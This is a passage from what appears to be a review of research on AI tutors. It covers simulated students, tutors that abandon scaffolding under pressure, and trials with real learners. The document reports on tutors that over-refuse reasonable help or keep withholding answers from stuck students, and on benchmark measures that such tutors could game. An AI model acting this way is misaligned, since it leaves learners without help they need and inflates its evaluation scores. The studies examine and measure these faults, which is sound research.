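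Do and colleagues told the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the models had no stated belief to maintain. When the researchers first asked the models to explain the wrong answer, several gave reasoning that matched the misconception, but they still abandoned it after any feedback. The study doesn't compare the models with real students, some of whom would also find their mistake after hearing only that the answer was wrong.

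*Hidden competence* is hard to remove because a model can't forget how to solve a problem when it plays a student. Developers train a model to be capable and then ask it to act as if it weren't, which Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. They propose that researchers state what a simulated student knows, where its errors come from, and how instruction changes its knowledge. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether this makes simulated students more realistic.

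*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated schoolchildren. Each simulated child had a profile listing what it knew and which misconceptions it held. Depending on the task, between 37% and 67% of the messages that broke the profile showed knowledge or methods the child shouldn't have had. The researchers selected conversations with at least one such message, so these figures don't show how common the problem is.

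The researchers then recreated the moments when a simulated child had shown too much competence. In a subtraction task, GPT-5.3-chat showed more competence than the child's profile allowed 62% of the time when it received only the teacher's question. When it also received the earlier conversation, the rate rose to between 70% and 90%, depending on how the conversation was supplied. A simulated student can therefore pass a test of separate questions and still be unreliable in the dialogues used for training.

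More capable models generally kept to their profiles better. This seems to conflict with Do and colleagues' finding that stronger problem solvers responded less selectively to feedback. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues gave the models an explicit description of the misconception. In both studies, extra reasoning before each reply did not make the simulated students more faithful, and it sometimes made them slightly less so.

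There is less direct evidence about *leaked profiles* and *shared biases*. Adak and colleagues suggest changing only the profile to see whether the student's replies change believably. For shared biases, they recommend judges from other model families and independent human checks. Eduardo's tests only partly follow this advice. On the TutorMoments benchmark, Macina, Kapur and Sachan used Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had played no part in training, as the student, but the judge was another Gemini model.

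*Unrealistic learning* can distort training even when the simulated student's messages sound natural. Eduardo's simulated student gained about as much from tutors that gave answers as from tutors that didn't, and it doesn't forget anything that is still in the conversation. Training with such a student doesn't teach a tutor to return to an idea later or give more practice.

### Using students with genuine errors

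Eduardo's student, Llama-3.1-8B, isn't role-playing and its errors are genuine, so feigned confusion shouldn't be a problem. Macina, Kapur and Sachan also measure the student's solve rate before the dialogue begins, so the tutor can't raise its reward by making the student look worse at the start.

This makes it harder for the tutor to get credit for knowledge the student was only hiding. But a language model's genuine errors may differ from children's. The model might lose track of a long calculation, for example, without having any misconception about fractions. In tests by Do and colleagues, the same Llama model corrected itself in 59% of cases after generic feedback. Those problems were simpler and the model was playing a role, so it may depend more on the tutor's help with Eduardo's harder problems.

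Do and colleagues also trained simulated students to change their answer only when feedback addressed the misconception. Their score for this is the correction rate after targeted feedback minus the average rate after misdirected and generic feedback. For Llama-3.1-8B in the table above, it is about 0.09. On these arithmetic problems, fine-tuning raised the score by 0.56 for Qwen3-4B and by 0.45 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains were only 0.25 and 0.09 on real multiple-choice questions with finer distinctions between misconceptions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples, so the models learned a rule about how students should respond rather than how real students do.

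### Training and testing with different students

The results of *Sherpa* suggest that a tutor trained with several kinds of simulated student can rely less on the quirks of any one. However, giving the same model several student profiles may change only how it talks, so that it still corrects itself after any objection.

Testing with a simulated student that wasn't used in training can show whether the tutor has merely adapted to the one that was. Eduardo's 27-billion-parameter tutor kept its advantage over the untuned model with the Gemini student, so it had not merely adapted to Llama. But this test can't detect a fault that both students share, such as responding to feedback with little regard for its content, which all seven models did in the study by Do and colleagues. Macina, Kapur and Sachan also had their tutors write single replies in chats with real students, but the students never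 answered those replies.

### Students trained on real records

Another approach is to train the simulated student on what real learners did. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on records from many learners, then adapted a copy to each of 60 individuals in chess, English writing or maths. The chess copies predicted a player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 given a description of the player. The advantage was much smaller in maths, where the copies correctly predicted 64% of the students' multiple-choice answers, compared with 61%.

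The researchers then used the general chess student, without the individual adaptations, to train a tutor by reinforcement learning. The tutor saw a real player's bad move and gave advice, the simulated student chose a new move, and a chess program measured the improvement. They trained another tutor in the same way with GPT-5.4 playing the student. Eight competitive chess players then rated the advice without knowing which tutor had written it:

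| Tutor | Advice without misleading errors | Quality of guidance out of 5 | Personalisation out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Training with GPT-5.4 as the student slightly improved the guidance but made the advice less personal. The advice may also have become less accurate, but the difference of four percentage points is only about three of the 74 ratings. A strong model that plays a student can probably find a good move even when the advice contains errors, so errors would reduce the tutor's reward only slightly.

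The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a more realistic student, because the StudentSim reward had two extra parts. One penalised advice that misdescribed the board, and the other scored whether the advice followed the intended teaching style. These parts closely match accuracy and personalisation, the two ratings that improved most. Yang and colleagues say they could add them because they had access to the student model's internals, but a developer could check a tutor's statements about the board without a simulated student.

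StudentSim also has a different standard for responses to help. Yang and colleagues count how often the simulated student switches to the correct answer after guidance, which it did 92% of the time in maths. They don't test the student with irrelevant guidance, so one that corrected itself after any objection would get a perfect score. For chess and maths, a language model wrote the guidance, and the target was the correct answer rather than what a real learner did after reading it. The records therefore make the student's first mistake more realistic, but in these two subjects they don't show how a real learner would respond to the tutor.

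## Whether the behaviour holds in real conversations

Most tests of tutors assume that students try to answer the tutor's questions. A real student who gets the question about the four friends may ask something else, insist on the answer or close the window. The tutor can then fail by handing over the solution or by continuing to ask questions that no longer help.

### How students respond to scaffolding

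*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared nine collections of tutoring chats, with about 9,100 chats in total according to its tables. Four collections come from research on good tutoring. The other five come from chatbots that real students used for their studies. Developers had prompted three of these chatbots to scaffold.

A model judge scored each exchange for scaffolding, from 1 (telling) to 5 (leaving the thinking to the student). It also scored the student's uptake from −1 to +1. After the question about the four friends, a reply of "9" would score +1. "9, so should I take away 9?" would score +0.5, because the student answers and adds a thought. Asking "What does a quarter mean?" instead of answering would score −0.5, and rejecting the tutor's approach would score −1.

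| Chats | Tutor | Student | Scaffolding | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | Teachers | Simulated | 3.70 | 0.75 |
| MathTutorBench | People | Simulated and real | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| QATD2k, maths | People | School students | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| PATS, literacy | Language model | Simulated | 3.60 | 0.59 |
| CoMTA, maths | Chatbot told to scaffold | School students | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| RECIPE4U, English writing | Chatbot told to scaffold | University students | 2.43 | 0.36 |
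| StemChat, science and engineering | Chatbot told to scaffold | University students | 2.86 | 0.30 |
| StudyChat, programming | Ordinary chatbot | University students | 1.67 | −0.02 |
| MathsChat | Ordinary chatbot | University students | 1.41 | −0.07 |

Real school students followed human tutors about as readily as simulated students did, so simulation alone doesn't explain the gap. Neagu and colleagues suggest that students can ignore a chatbot without seeming rude, which is harder with a person. But the four collections with the lowest uptake are also the only ones from universities. The school students in CoMTA, who used a chatbot on Khan Academy, scored 0.68, though that collection was selected to show effective use. The students' age may explain part of the gap.

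Within the three collections from chatbots told to scaffold, scaffolding scores correlated weakly with uptake scores, with correlations from 0.09 to 0.33. Uptake could also be causing the scaffolding, because a cooperative student makes it easier for a tutor to keep scaffolding.

The students in the deployed chats usually opened the conversation and decided what to ask. Some returned to the same chat much later with a new topic. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) reports that students in higher-level computer science courses ignored around 70% of an assistant's follow-up questions, while those in an introductory course answered around 46%. Students' own questions can also be hard to interpret. In *HelpCoach* (2026), students specified both the knowledge and the kind of support they wanted in fewer than a quarter of their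 questions.

Low uptake isn't necessarily bad for learning. A student who doesn't know what a quarter is should ask, even though the question scores −0.5. But "I don't know" scores +1, because it doesn't change the direction of the conversation. The score measures who directs the conversation rather than whether the student is thinking. It is also imprecise. Two human raters agreed with the judge on 79% of chats on average, but on only 57% of chats with an average score of about +0.5.

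### What this means for benchmark scores

Neagu and colleagues show that the benchmarks leave out many of the situations that deployed tutors face. Almost all the benchmark chats combine high scaffolding with high uptake, whereas the chats from two of the scaffolding chatbots cover nearly the whole range of both scores. Neagu and colleagues did not rescore any tutor with less cooperative students, so their study doesn't show how far benchmark scores would fall.

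A high score on MathTutorBench therefore reflects how a tutor continues a conversation with a student who is following along. It is weak evidence of what the tutor does when the student answers a question with another question. Training has the same gap, since several of the tuned tutors learned from MathDial, and TutorRL's simulated student was instructed to let the teacher guide it.

The comparison probably understates the problem in one respect, because it leaves out chats with only one exchange, such as those where a student read the tutor's first question and left. The deployed chatbots also relied on prompts rather than tuning, so the study doesn't show whether tuned tutors would do better.

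### Tutors that stop scaffolding

In *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment*, Shao, Wu and colleagues (2026) study tutors that start by guiding the student but stop under sustained pressure. They call this scaffolding collapse and distinguish five forms: revealing the answer, lecturing, no longer asking questions, ignoring a misconception, and abandoning the tutor's role to solve the problem.

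They test for collapse with 500 problems in mathematics, computer science, physics, chemistry and biology. A language model plays a student who keeps trying to get the solution, for up to 16 turns. GPT-5.1 judges each reply and ends the conversation at the first collapse. The test produces three measures:

- Collapse rate: the share of conversations in which the tutor collapses
- Onset: the average turn of the first collapse, counting only conversations that collapse
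- Over-refusal: the share of conversations in which the tutor refuses reasonable help

The results depend on how effectively the simulated student presses for the answer. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, tested many tutors, including some tuned for teaching. They found that simulated students who had only been prompted to seek the answer often pressed ineffectively, so a tutor that withstands them may still give in to a more persistent student.

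### Training on the model's internal states

Shao and colleagues started from 500 dialogues in which the tutor guides the student. A language model wrote five collapsed versions of each, one for each form of collapse. Matching the tutor's messages produced 7,022 pairs of guiding and collapsed replies, of which 4,212 went into training.

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to imitate the guiding replies and froze a copy. They then continued training the model with an imitation loss, a weighted version of DPO and a third loss on the model's internal states.

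Early collapses get higher weights because they spoil more of the conversation. In a ten-turn dialogue, the pair at the turn where the collapse happens gets a weight of 2.8 if that is turn 3 and 2.2 if it is turn 9. Pairs from before the collapse get a weight one point lower than the pair at the collapse. The program then rescales the weights within each batch.

The third loss uses *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes as it processes text. For each reply, the researchers average the hidden states over all its tokens and rescale the result to a standard length. In the frozen copy, they find the average state for guiding replies and the average state for collapsed ones. The line from the first average to the second gives a "collapse direction". For each pair, they measure how far apart the two replies lie along this direction, in the frozen copy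 (p_ref) and in the model being trained (p):

loss = weight × (max(0, p_ref − p))²

Suppose the frozen copy separates a pair by 0.5. If training shrinks the separation to 0.3, the loss before weighting is 0.2² = 0.04. If the separation grows to 0.6, the loss is zero. The loss therefore preserves the model's existing separation between guiding and collapsing without widening it.

The researchers apply this loss to four middle layers, where they found the largest shift towards collapse. The shift was already visible in the tutor's message before the collapse. They take this as a sign that the internal change comes first. But the student in these dialogues was already pressing for the answer, so the earlier shift may partly reflect the student's messages.

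### Comparison with preference training

The fairest comparison uses the same base model and training data and changes only the losses. The researchers ran it on 200 problems:

| Training | Collapse rate | Onset | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47.0% | Turn 2.2 | 26.5% |
| Imitation and ordinary DPO | 40.5% | Turn 3.7 | 18.0% |
| Imitation and weighted DPO | 37.5% | Turn 4.3 | 14.5% |
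| Imitation and hidden-state loss | 39.0% | Turn 5.5 | 11.5% |
| All three losses | 36.0% | Turn 7.8 | 6.0% |

The full method prevented collapse in only nine more conversations out of 200 than ordinary DPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It did more to delay collapse and to reduce refusals, which fell from 36 conversations to 12. The researchers also chose its settings using these same problems, which favours the full method.

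The collapse rate was very sensitive to one of those settings, the number of trained parameters. Halving that number raised the rate from 36% to 48.5%, and doubling it raised the rate to 51%. Both changes are much larger than the method's advantage over DPO, so a better-tuned DPO run might have done as well.

On the 500 test problems, the full method collapsed in 24% to 32% of conversations, depending on the subject. TutorRL-7B collapsed in 31% to 42%, but it has a different base model and was not trained to resist this kind of pressure. Another preference-trained model collapsed in 86% to 91%. Its preferences came from general chat data, so this result is weak evidence about preference training for tutoring. Checking replies before release and regenerating the bad ones still left a collapse rate of 38% to 48%.

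The choice of judge mattered even more. For the same tutor on the 200 problems, the collapse rate was 36% with GPT-5.1 as judge, 52% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 84.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 87% with Doubao-Seed-1.8. Three human experts averaged 35.2%, so the researchers used GPT-5.1. The similar rates make GPT-5.1's figures more credible than the other judges', though they don't prove that it and the experts flagged the same conversations.

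### Tutors that keep asking

A tutor that never gives the answer can also fail students. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, analysed 1,260 sessions in which university students used a chemistry tutor. The tutor was GPT-4o, prompted never to solve the problem and to give increasingly specific hints after mistakes. It took students through four scripted questions about how to plan a solution.

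The researchers counted a student as stuck if a message contained a mistake, expressed doubt or asked for help. They counted a recovery when the student's next message was completely correct. Students recovered after 39.7% of first stuck messages, 26.2% of third ones and 18.8% of those from the sixth onwards.

Questions seemed to help most at the start. The researchers estimated how much higher the recovery rate was when a reply included each kind of move, allowing for the type of difficulty and the stage of the problem:

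| Tutor's move | At the first stuck message | At the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted question | +20 points | +3 points |
| Follow-up question | +15 points | +3 points |
| Addressing the student's mistake | +5 points | +12 points |

After one scripted question had failed, 39.8% of students recovered when the tutor addressed the mistake, compared with 28.1% when it asked another scripted question. These figures come from ordinary use, not an experiment, and students still stuck after four messages probably differ from those who recover quickly. A correct next message also doesn't prove that a student has learned. But the results fit the original idea of scaffolding, in which a tutor gives more specific help after a failure.

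In a fifth of the logged sessions, the student gave up within ten messages, before reaching the calculation. In these sessions, the tutor tended to keep asking which concepts were relevant when the student couldn't answer. Even after the conversation had moved on to strategy, the next turn returned to concepts 60% of the time, compared with 18% in sessions that reached the calculation.

A student who lacks a key fact has little chance of answering guiding questions that depend on it. In one exchange, a chemistry problem gave the average atomic mass of a sample containing two forms of cobalt, and the student thought it was greater than the mass of either form. The researchers replayed this moment with a model told to guide the student without giving the answer, and it asked how to write the two forms as fractions and how those fractions could produce the average. The deployed tutor first supplied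 the missing fact, that the reported mass is a weighted average and must lie between the two masses, and then asked how to use it.

Across 150 such moments, the model with the simple instruction asked a question every time and never gave a hint or partial answer. A similar instruction may help explain LearnLM's small gain with TutorRL's simulated student.

### Frustration and abandonment

Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, had 131 adults solve three Python problems, each with a different tutor. One tutor answered on request. Another only asked questions unless the learner gave up or stayed stuck for too long. The third adapted its help, first asking a question, then giving a hint, then working through a similar case. If all three failed, it made that one decision for the learner. Once the learner made progress, it returned to its lightest help.

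| Tutor | Frustration, 1 to 5 | Sessions with signs of distress | Complete programs written in chat, per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on request | 2.02 | 0.8% | 0.84 |
| Only asks questions | 2.73 | 16.0% | 0.19 |
| Adapts | 2.44 | 8.4% | 0.89 |

The adaptive tutor frustrated learners less than the one that only asked questions, but it also wrote complete programs about as often as the one that answered on request. Learners may have been less frustrated partly because they got finished code. When asked directly which tutor was the most frustrating, equal numbers chose the adaptive and question-only tutors. The analysis includes only people who finished all three problems, so it can't show how many left because of a particular tutor.

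Students can also use a different tool, or switch off a tutor's restrictions if it lets them, as half of 885 students did in a study cited by Hou and colleagues. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 132 programming students, comparing tutors that asked questions with tutors that gave short, direct explanations. Some versions could see the problem and the student's code, but others could not. Students rated the questioning tutor that could see their code 3.53 out of 5 for helping them complete the tasks, and the other three versions between 4.12 and 4.27.

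In that lowest-rated group, 7 of 30 students (23%) turned to another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups. The difference is too small to rule out chance. A student with the other questioning tutor complained of "circle reasoning" because the tutor kept answering questions with more questions. Losing students this way matters more because many students in school trials hardly use their tutors.

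Students sometimes accept questioning even when it takes longer. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), sessions with a questioning tutor took 13.3 minutes on average, about twice as long as sessions with explanations or correct answers. Yet students found questioning less burdensome than explanations alone, and the benefit was larger for those with lower scores beforehand. But *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) reports that students under severe time pressure resisted sequences of questions they couldn't skip. Whether students accept the questions may depend on how much time they have and whether the questions help them make progress.

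### Measures that would catch excessive withholding

A tutor can score higher on the usual measures by asking too many questions. Shao and colleagues' judge marks a reply as collapsed if it doesn't contain a guiding question, even if the student needs a fact or has just finished the problem. It counts over-refusal only when the tutor refuses a normal request. A tutor that always asked "What is the next step?" would probably do well on both measures. Neagu and colleagues acknowledge a related flaw in their scale, which gives a low scaffolding score to a chatbot that confirms a correct answer.

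Other measures could detect the problem in transcripts:

| Student's situation | Excessive withholding in the pencil problem | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck | The student gets the question about the four friends wrong twice, and the tutor rewords it | Recovery rate after each failed question, and how often the tutor then changes its approach |
| Already right | The student explains why the answer is 27, and the tutor asks for a quarter of 36 again | Number of questions about the same step after a correct explanation |
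| Lacks a fact | The student says they don't know what a quarter is, and the tutor asks what they think it means | How often the tutor supplies a missing fact when the student can't work it out |

A student who doesn't answer a tutor's question isn't necessarily stuck, so a measure of whether students are stuck needs to include changes to their work as well as their replies. Hou and colleagues examined 515 occasions on which the adaptive tutor reduced its help, and only 282 followed an answer to its question. In many of the others, the student had pasted in a new plan or program. The tutor later had to settle 28.8% of the open decisions itself when the student's message had addressed the right decision, and 40.3% when it had not. The length or depth of the message was a poorer guide to how often the tutor would have to do this. It settled 20.4% of decisions after a bare claim that everything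 was fine and 30.3% after a full explanation.

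## What trials with real learners show

Few researchers have measured whether people learn from these tutors. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 10 measured learning in people, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the other 78 set out to improve something else, such as a simulated student, so not measuring learning in people was not always a shortcoming. The survey covers work through August 2026, so it misses two large trials that appeared later that year.

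Some trials with learners test a model that a developer has tuned for teaching. Others test a general model with safeguards that limit its help, or give students a tutor and let them decide how to use it. To find out whether tuning itself helps people learn, researchers would have to give one group the tuned model and another the same model without the tuning, use the same prompt for both, and test everyone without a tutor. None of the following trials makes that comparison.

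### LearnLM in five UK schools

The trial that comes closest used LearnLM, which Google had trained partly on raters' judgements. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi tested it for seven weeks with 165 students aged 13 to 15 on Eedi's maths platform (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). Students there work through short units of multiple-choice questions. If a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform provided help.

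The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a pre-written hint about their mistake and 74 to chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM with a human tutor supervising. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs, often on the same day. As supervisors, they read every message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it.

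LearnLM was prompted to ask one question at a time and not to give the answer. The prompt also included the correct answer, the student's wrong choice and the misconception that usually leads to that choice, so the model did not have to diagnose the mistake from scratch, a task that tuned models often do badly.

The researchers estimated these success rates after each kind of help:

| Outcome | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
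|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one correct answer in the rest of the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

A student may do well on the first two outcomes because the tutor gave most of the answer away, as with TutorRL's retest. The third outcome is better evidence of learning because the question covers a new topic and the student answers it before the platform offers any help with that unit.

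On this outcome, LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points. Under the researchers' statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between −1.4 and +12.4 points (the 95% credible interval), and a 93.6% probability that it favours LearnLM. The result is promising, but it is compatible with no difference or a small advantage for the human tutors. Students answered only one question per session for this measure, on the same day as the chat, so the result doesn't show whether the learning lasted.

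The advantage over hints looks more certain, at about 10 points and with a probability above 99.9%. But this comparison is mostly between different students, each of whom contributed many observations. The analysis adjusts for students' earlier performance but doesn't appear to allow for other similarities between answers from the same student, so it may overstate the certainty. If a student cancelled a chat before it began, the platform gave a hint instead, and the researchers counted the session as a hint. Some of the hint results therefore come from students who didn't want a tutor at the time.

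### What the supervisors changed

The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts without edits. In another 2%, they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. A later review found five drafts with factual errors and none with harmful content.

Tutors most often edited drafts because of the pace of the conversation, which accounted for 44.3% of edits, or about one draft in nine. Typically, the student had found the answer and LearnLM's draft asked why it was right, but the tutor let the student move on. All five tutors interviewed raised this problem. One said that students "just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question, so the tutor had to override the model.

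LearnLM's main fault in this trial was therefore asking too many questions, as with the prompted chemistry tutor that kept asking stuck students about concepts. Tuning may not be the only cause, because the prompt allowed the model either to send a student with the right answer back to the lesson or to "dig deeper" in case the student was guessing. The supervisors removed many of the extra questions, so the trial doesn't show how students would have done with LearnLM alone.

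Supervision also makes the comparison with human tutors hard to interpret, because both groups had a teacher and one also had a model. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier randomised trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors. Students were more likely to master maths topics when their tutors had these suggestions, and the tutors asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. Teachers may benefit from a model's suggestions whether or not anyone has tuned the model. Tutors interviewed in the LearnLM trial also said they had picked up new questions from LearnLM. If they used these when working alone, the trial would underestimate LearnLM's contribution.

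The trial is good evidence that a tuned model can draft useful messages for teachers, but it can't show how much the tuning improved them, because no group used Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model Google tuned to make this version of LearnLM. The untuned model might have done as well with the same prompt, information about the misconception and supervisors.

### A larger trial and a standardised test

Eedi and Google DeepMind have since run a trial about seven times larger. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports that 1,179 students in 10 UK schools practised maths on the platform for 30 to 35 minutes a week. Each student received one of four kinds of help throughout: the platform's standard help, a human tutor, an AI tutor whose messages a person approved, or the same supervised AI tutor with a summary of the student's past misconceptions and habits.

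Students with any kind of tutor answered 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions correctly, compared with 43% for students with the standard help. The AI and human tutors did about equally well, so the larger trial did not reproduce LearnLM's small lead from the year before. The summary of each student's history made little difference, perhaps because the AI already had information about the misconception behind each wrong answer.

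A total of 916 students took a standardised maths test before and after the ten-week trial. Those with an AI tutor scored about the same as those with the standard help, and those with a human tutor scored slightly lower. According to The 74, this is probably because the tutored students covered less material in more depth.

The students may still have learned something from the conversations. Ten weekly sessions amount to five or six hours, and students talked to a tutor only after a mistake, so a broad test would contain few questions on the topics they had discussed. But the result shows that better answers shortly after a conversation don't necessarily lead to better results on a test of the whole subject.

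Tutored girls tended to score slightly higher on the standardised test than girls with the standard help, while tutored boys scored lower, especially with human tutors. The researchers call these findings tentative and suggest that a compulsory chat after every mistake may feel like a sign of failure, and that text chat may favour confident readers and writers. If so, the timing and form of the help could matter as much as the tutor's choice of questions.

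The four kinds of help differed in who tutored and in what the AI knew about the student, so no comparison between them isolates the effect of training a model to teach. In September 2026, Eedi began another trial, with more than 15,000 students, in which the AI talks to students directly and a person steps in only if a conversation goes wrong. This trial should better show what happens when no teacher corrects the pace of each conversation.

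### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

Google DeepMind has also tested Gemini's Guided Learning, the study mode that combines instructions with a model given some training for teaching. *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (The Context, 2026) reports on an eight-week trial with 1,763 junior secondary students in 12 schools. The researchers registered in advance what they would measure, so they could not choose the most favourable outcome afterwards.

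Students with Guided Learning scored 0.258 standard deviations higher in maths than the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, that would put an average student in the Guided Learning group ahead of about 60% of the control group. The report equates the gain with 1.2–1.7 years of typical progress, but such conversions depend heavily on how much local students normally learn in a year.

This is the most encouraging result for a tutor that uses a tuned model, and it's much larger than anything the UK trials found on a broad test. However, the trial compared a whole programme with a control group. The programme also included a capable model, a teaching prompt and whatever classroom arrangements came with them, so an untuned model in the same programme might have produced much of the gain.

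### A chatbot with and without limits

The best test of limiting help is a trial that used prompts instead of tuning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. According to The Hechinger Report, teachers first reviewed a lesson the students had already had. Each class then practised the same problems in one of three randomly assigned ways.

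One of three groups of students used GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give hints instead of answers and drew on material from teachers. The third had only its usual resources, such as the textbook. Afterwards, all the students took an exam without AI.

| Practice | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
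|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

Both chatbots improved students' performance during practice, and GPT Tutor improved it greatly. On the exam, however, neither group did better than students without AI, and the group with unrestricted help did worse. A high success rate during tutoring is therefore poor evidence of learning in people, as it was with simulated students who could copy from the conversation.

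Limiting the chatbot to hints removed most or all of the harm. This supports training models to withhold answers, but GPT Tutor also had the teachers' material, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding. GPT Tutor produced no gain over ordinary practice, which suggests that withholding answers isn't enough to improve learning beyond it. Oreopoulos and colleagues say the reason is unclear, but suggest that students may have disengaged once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them the answers.

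The trial used GPT-4, now an old model, and a newer model might give better hints. But the difference between the two chatbots came from how the researchers set them up, and students can still ask a current chatbot for answers.

### Physics lessons at Harvard

A smaller trial gave a much more favourable result. Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues (2025) had 194 Harvard undergraduates learn one physics topic with an AI tutor and another in class. One group used the tutor in the first week while the other attended class, and they swapped in the second week. The researchers built the tutor for these lessons using a prompt and prepared material instead of training a model.

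According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, students learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, and in less time. The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students work on and discuss problems instead of only listening to a lecture. Each student was also tested before and after each lesson. A later re-analysis, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, calls the design solid because every student used the tutor and attended the class.

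The trial shows that a carefully designed lesson with a prompted model can teach well. It doesn't isolate the effect of the tutor's behaviour, because students with the AI could also work at their own pace outside the classroom. It covered only two lessons, so it provides little evidence on whether students would keep using the tutor for a whole course or remember more at the end. Harvard physics students may also need less encouragement to answer a tutor's questions than thirteen-year-olds in a compulsory maths class.

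### The same practice with and without a tutor

Oreopoulos and colleagues made a closer comparison on a practice platform called NUMI. In March 2026, more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in Hamilton County, Tennessee, used it for one class period. All had instructional videos, problems, immediate feedback and worked solutions. Half also had an AI tutor designed to avoid giving direct answers. When these students made a mistake, the tutor took them through the problem step by step, whereas the others saw a worked solution.

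The platform also randomly assigned half the students to a "mastery" rule, which required them to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. A student who copied an answer would then get stuck on the next question. About a week later, the students took a short test in class, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic they had not. Teachers were told not to help with the maths.

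Under the mastery rule, the AI tutor changed what happened after a mistake:

| Outcome after a mistake | Difference with the AI tutor |
|---|---|
| Next answer correct | 8.5 percentage points more often |
| Attempts before the next correct answer | 0.96 fewer |
| Time until the next correct answer | 2.88 minutes longer |

These figures need some caution because they include only students who made a mistake, and the tutor affected which students made one. A hint button also helped students before their first attempt. Still, students practiced more slowly and repeated fewer errors, as one would expect if the scaffolding worked.

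The effect on the later test was modest. Among students under the mastery rule, 40.2% of those with the AI tutor correctly answered the test question on the first exercise they had practised, compared with 37.0% of those without it. If the tutor had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6.5% of the time. The two groups did about equally well on the matching question about the topic they hadn't practised, which makes it less likely that the AI group was simply better at maths.

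The researchers chose the first exercise as the clearest comparison because fewer students reached the second. Their analysis plan, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), had instead focused mainly on the difference between each student's practised and unpractised topics. On that measure, the extra benefit of the tutor under the mastery rule was positive but too imprecise to rule out no benefit. Without the rule, the tutor's effect was close to zero.

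The mastery rule alone raised the share of students who gave three correct answers in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but it did not improve students' results a week later. Some may have guessed until they got three right by luck, and others may have understood the method briefly and then forgotten it. A reward for tutors would have the same flaw if it counted three correct answers in a row as mastery.

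One advantage of NUMI over many AI tutors was that students used it. The tutor appeared after a mistake, so students didn't have to open a chat window and think of a question. On average, students who had the AI tutor under the mastery rule went through more than two of its step-by-step explanations, and about 42% typed at least one substantive message about maths.

### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

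Some trials test the effect of giving students access to a tutor, regardless of whether or how they use it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial, run in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would add the university's AI assistant to their course website.

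Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant. An average student with the assistant would rank below about 64% of students without it. Recorded participation on the course website, such as quizzes, discussions and submitted assignments, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Across all courses, grades dropped by 0.29 standard deviations, but the evidence for this was weaker.

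The assistant was GPT-4o with access to course materials chosen by the instructor. By default it answered students directly, but it also had a mode that guided them towards an answer. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education professor Brendan Bartanen (2026) quotes Liu and colleagues as saying that only two instructors had the assistant in the guiding mode at the end of the term. Liu and colleagues caution that their findings don't establish the effects of tutoring with more scaffolding.

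Students mostly used the assistant in the way its default mode encouraged. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a conference version of the paper, reports that about 74% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions. Only 11% involved practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work.

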